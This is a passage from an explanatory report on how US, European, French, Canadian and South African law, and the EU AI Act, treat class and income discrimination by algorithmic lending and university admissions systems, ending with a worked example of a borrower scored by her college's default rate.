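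The same legal difference affects how a college can adjust a model. The researchers at the University of California, Irvine, trained their model to make favourable predictions at similar rates for richer and poorer applicants. A college could say openly that it did this with income, but doing it with race would create a written record of adjusting decisions to reach a racial result. Even a test by race run only to check for bias could become evidence in a lawsuit if the college then changed how much income counts.

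### Federal inquiries into admissions

The federal government is collecting data to check how colleges have responded to SFFA. Insurance Journal's *Trump's Demand for Admissions Data Sends Wary Colleges Scrambling* (2026) describes the demand for figures by race as integral to the White House's campaign to reshape higher education, and notes that colleges found to have violated discrimination law could lose federal funds and student aid. The survey is aimed mainly at race, but it also covers family income and parents' education, so it could produce unusually detailed information about class.

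Congress has also examined admissions software under antitrust law, which does not depend on a list of protected groups. In October 2025, Grassley, Jordan and colleagues (2025) wrote to EAB, a company that serves colleges, as part of an inquiry by the House and Senate judiciary committees. They were concerned that colleges might be using shared software to coordinate prices, financial aid and admissions. If colleges did use an algorithm to hold down financial aid, students who need aid would be among the main victims, and antitrust law would not need to list income to apply.

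In September 2026, the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office for the inquiry that deals most directly with AI. In its letter, the committee asked about impartial treatment and about how colleges detect applicants who use AI to write their essays. The letter mentions neither race nor class, so the auditors may compare results by income and parents' education but do not have to.

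## Countries that protect social origin, and the European rules on AI

People in several other countries can bring a legal complaint about being treated worse because of their class. The laws differ in their wording and in whom they bind, and even a broadly worded protection may not apply to a private bank.

| Law | Words that reach class | Who must obey |
|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 14 | "social origin", "property", "birth or other status" | The 46 member states |
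| EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, Article 21 | "social origin", "property", "birth" | EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law |
| Quebec's Charter of Human Rights and Freedoms | "social condition" | Public bodies and private businesses |
| French anti-discrimination law, as amended in June 2016 | Particular vulnerability resulting from a person's economic situation | Public bodies and private businesses |
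| South Africa's equality statute of 2000 | "social origin", "birth", and unlisted grounds such as poverty | The state and everyone else |
| UK Equality Act 2010, section 1 | "socio-economic disadvantage" | Certain public bodies in Scotland and Wales |

Article 14 of the Convention applies only alongside another Convention right. Those rights include education, which the European Court of Human Rights extends to universities, but not borrowing money. A rejected applicant could therefore use Article 14 against a state university much more easily than a rejected borrower could use it over a private loan. The EU Charter has a similar weakness, because the EU has detailed equality laws on race and sex but none on social origin or property.

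France makes it a crime to refuse someone a service because of their economic vulnerability, punishable by up to three years in prison and a €45,000 fine. The vulnerability must be apparent or known to the person who discriminates. That condition fits a landlord who sees a shelter's address on a form, but it is unclear how a court would apply it to a lender whose model infers poverty from phone data without anyone noticing. French law also prohibits discrimination based on place of residence, which could cover some uses of postcodes.

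South Africa has the most direct rule on credit models. Its National Credit Act of 2005 lets lenders design their own scoring systems but prohibits systems that sort risk by a ground in the constitution's equality clause. That clause names social origin and birth, but not income. A separate equality statute tells the government to consider adding socio-economic status to the statute's main list of prohibited grounds, and defines that status to include poverty and low educational qualifications.

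The British duty is much weaker. Public bodies must consider how their strategic decisions could reduce inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage, but individuals cannot sue for damages if they fail to do so. The duty does not apply to banks, and no government before 2024 brought it into force in England.

These grounds also protect different people. "Economic vulnerability" fits a borrower who is poor now, while "social origin" fits a well-paid borrower whose parents left school at 16. Social origin therefore comes closer to protecting first-generation applicants.

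### Poverty and inability to pay in court

Few decided cases on these grounds concern credit or college admissions. The most useful rulings on ability to pay come from Canadian housing disputes.

In *Gauthier* (1993), Quebec's Human Rights Tribunal linked social condition to a person's occupation, income, education or family background, and to how other people perceive them. Many of the tribunal's cases involve landlords who turned away people on welfare. In *Whittom* (1993) and similar rulings, it held that assuming a welfare recipient will not pay is discrimination. A landlord may still check whether an individual applicant can pay, for example by asking about her rent payment history.

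The Ontario case of *Kearney v. Bramalea* (1998) concerned landlords who refused tenants whose rent would exceed a set share of their income, often 30%. Ontario does not protect low income itself, but in housing it protects people on public assistance, along with groups such as women and young people. The board that heard the case found that the rule disproportionately excluded these groups, and that the landlords had not shown that it predicted who would fail to pay. A lender with good repayment data would have a stronger defence, but one that had copied a debt-to-income limit from its competitors without testing it could lose for the same reason.

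The closest case on automated lending is from Finland in 2018. A man applied for credit to buy building materials online, and the lender's statistical system turned him down based on his age, sex, first language and place of residence, without the lender assessing his own income. Finland's discrimination tribunal found that he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker, and banned the practice under threat of a €100,000 fine. Social class was not one of the grounds, but the tribunal's objection would apply equally to scoring someone by her former classmates' repayment record.

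The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In *Garib v. the Netherlands* (2017), a single mother on welfare wanted to move to another home in the same part of Rotterdam. The city refused her a permit because it required recent arrivals in the region to have income from sources such as work. The Court ruled by twelve votes to five that this did not violate her freedom to choose where to live. It did not decide whether the rule discriminated against poor people, because she had raised that argument too late.

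Two education cases show how much discretion governments have. In 2012 two students asked an English court to overturn the rise in university fees to as much as £9,000 a year, arguing partly that it would deter poorer applicants. The judges rejected the human rights claim because the government lent students the money for fees and offered extra help to those from poorer families. In *Altınay v. Turkey* (2013), the European Court considered a formula that gave less weight to the exam scores of some university applicants from vocational schools. It accepted the aim of raising standards, but found a violation because Turkey had changed the formula while the applicant was at school and made no allowance for pupils already there. A university could draw the fairly narrow lesson that it may consider the type of school an applicant attended, but should not introduce such a rule without warning for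 people who have already chosen their school.

Cases are probably scarce for several reasons. The Convention and the Charter were written for governments, but the most common disputes about money are with private companies. To sue, a borrower has to know why a lender refused her, and a claim over a small loan may cost more than the loan. People who do sue have good reason to choose a ground with more case law, such as race or receipt of public assistance. De Schutter, who wants more countries to ban discrimination against people in poverty, therefore has few rulings on lending or admissions to show what such a ban would do.

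### What a European lender may consider

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 applies the Charter's protected grounds to private lending. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Published in OJ CCD II*, 2023). Directives work through national laws, so a borrower's legal protection depends partly on how her country has written and enforced those laws.

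The directive covers ordinary consumer loans of up to €100,000, according to Elvinger Hoss' *Enhanced consumer protection in loans and distance financial services contracts*. The European Parliament says it now also covers loans below €200 and buy-now-pay-later products, which would include purchases like those in the German furniture shop study. A separate directive covers mortgages.

Article 6 of the directive (Council of the EU, 2023) requires member states to ensure that conditions for getting credit do not discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter. Those grounds include social origin, property and birth, so the directive goes well beyond the American list in ECOA. But the same article allows different conditions that are "duly justified by objective criteria". A lender that charges poorer people more will point to their default rates, and the directive does not define how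 strong that evidence must be.

Article 18 requires lenders to assess whether a borrower can repay, using relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". The information must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health records. They also may not rely only on credit history, a rule that could help people who have little of it. If the assessment shows that the borrower probably cannot repay, the lender must refuse the loan.

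This approach separates poverty from inability to pay more clearly than a ban on class discrimination could by itself. Lenders must assess income, but they would find it hard to justify using information with no clear link to the borrower's finances. Like the approved list of inputs that Gillis criticised, the approach may exclude data that would have helped a careful borrower.

When a lender uses automated processing to assess a borrower, she also has the right to ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have a person review the decision. In the directive's introductory text, the Council of the EU says that the explanation should include the "main variables" and that a review need not end in a loan. The lender must also tell the borrower if it used automated processing to set her price.

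### Lending and admissions under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts automated lending and admissions in its "high-risk" category, the strictest one below a ban. The lending entry, quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), covers systems meant to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes an exception for detecting financial fraud. One education entry covers systems that determine access or admission to institutions at every level, and another covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. An algorithm like the one Ofqual used for exam grades could fall under the second education entry if it counted as AI.

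Some lending and admissions programs fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The Act does not generally treat a simple formula written by hand as AI, so a scorecard like Earnest's might not be covered. A system that only prepares a file for a human decision can also be exempt, unless it profiles people. A university using an essay reader like Virginia Tech's might claim this exemption, but the claim would probably fail if the program evaluates each applicant to predict how well she will do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) offer examples to help developers classify their systems.

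The company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data, document how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it. The lender or university that uses it must assign competent people to that oversight and monitor the results. Before first using the system, lenders and public universities must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, including which groups it could harm. An applicant who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision.

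None of these duties sets a maximum gap between rich and poor applicants, but developers must look for bias, and the wording could include class bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, describes the relevant biases as those likely to harm health or safety, "have a negative impact on fundamental rights" or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The last phrase mostly covers traits already protected by equality laws. The phrase about fundamental rights is broader, because the Charter prohibits discrimination by social origin and property. A developer could still read that phrase narrowly and test only for sex and ethnicity.

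Testing for class bias is legally easier in one respect, because income and parents' schooling do not count as sensitive data. The amended Act lets developers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias only when other data will not work, and under strict safeguards. A university that holds data on income and parents' schooling can compare its admission rates by class under the ordinary data protection rules. A lender would need a good reason to start asking about parents' schooling.

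The duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the duties to December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for the technical standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards.

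| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on social scoring |
| 20 November 2026 | National rules under the Consumer Credit Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for credit scoring and admissions |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The last date matters because the Act largely exempts systems already in use by then. If a private lender introduces its model in November 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only after the lender significantly changes the model's design. A lender could keep the exemption for years by leaving an old model alone, but will probably lose it fairly soon if it regularly rebuilds the model. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include many state universities' admissions software, must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

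Once the duties apply, national equality bodies will be able to obtain the documents that regulators hold on a system. Applicants rarely see how a model works, so this access may be one of the more useful parts of the Act for someone trying to prove discrimination.

### The ban on social scoring

The AI Act already bans some scoring outright. According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if an AI system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The score must also lead to worse treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

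The Commission counts income, address, profession and economic situation among personal characteristics. It also notes that the ban could cover unfair treatment "beyond EU non-discrimination law", which protects only certain groups. Someone could therefore rely on the ban without showing that class is a protected ground. In one of the Commission's examples, a public authority looking for fraud in student housing grants treats a student's level of education as a sign of risk.

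The ban on social scoring does not cover ordinary credit scoring. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives as a lawful example a score based on a customer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* adds that the lender must not rely on data from unrelated social settings or treat people disproportionately. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) warns that a creditworthiness score based on unrelated personal characteristics could amount to social scoring. A bank may therefore give an applicant a low score because she is poor, as long as it bases the score on her finances.

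A different ban in the Act refers directly to class. It covers AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or "specific social or economic situation". The ban concerns manipulation that causes significant harm, such as pushing ruinous loans at people in debt, and does not help someone whom a lender has refused.

### A lender that scores applicants by college

Jana earns €28,000 a year and asks an online lender for €6,000 over five years to buy a used car. She lives in an EU country whose own equality law does not list class as a protected ground. The lender's machine-learning model uses the default rate among former students of each applicant's college, and the rate for Jana's college is high. The lender offers her 11% interest, but would offer 9% to someone with the same pay and debts who
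 graduated from another college. The difference costs her about €350 over the five years.

The Consumer Credit Directive covers the loan and already applies. It allows the lender to use Jana's income, expenses and debts. The directive doesn't list college among its examples of permitted information, so the lender would have to argue that her college is part of her "other financial and economic circumstances" and is necessary information. That argument fails if the college predicts default only because it stands in for income, as in the first version of Ana and Ben's case, since the lender already knows what Jana earns. The lender has some basis for the argument if graduates of her college default more often even at the same income. It would have a stronger case with a tuition loan, because the directive's introductory text mentions evidence of future income for loans that finance studies.

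Jana's college is not a ground in the Charter, so to claim discrimination she would have to show that using it disadvantages people by social origin. Suppose the lender has 1,000 borrowers from her college and 1,000 from the other one, and that 600 of the first group and 200 of the second have parents without degrees. Then 75% of first-generation borrowers pay the higher rate (600 of 800), compared with 33% of the others (400 of 1,200). That is a large gap, but Article 6 does not explicitly cover indirect effects like this one, and a court would have to accept that parents' schooling is part of social origin. The lender could also argue that its default figures are objective criteria.

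She could next turn to the social scoring ban and argue that the lender used a fact about her education against her in an unrelated setting, much like the authority that checked student housing grants. The lender would reply that its purpose is legitimate and that education has some connection with earning power. It might add that one fact about where she studied is not an evaluation "over a certain period of time". How a court would rule is uncertain, and the Commission's guidelines do not bind judges.

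The high-risk duties do not yet help her. From December 2027 the developer would have to examine the model for bias, but only if the model was new or had changed significantly by then. Even a thorough examination might cover just the usual protected groups.

Unlike the hypothetical Howard graduate under ECOA, Jana has a right to ask how the lender assessed her even though it approved the loan. A proper answer should mention her college if it was one of the main variables. She can then ask for a person to review the decision, but the reviewer may look at her college's default rate and confirm the price.

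Moving to France would not obviously help Jana. The French ground protects economically vulnerable people, and she has a steady job. She complains that she is paying for her classmates' circumstances, and perhaps for their parents'. "Social origin" describes that complaint better, but to prove discrimination on that ground she would need figures on parents' schooling, and no European rule requires her lender to collect them.
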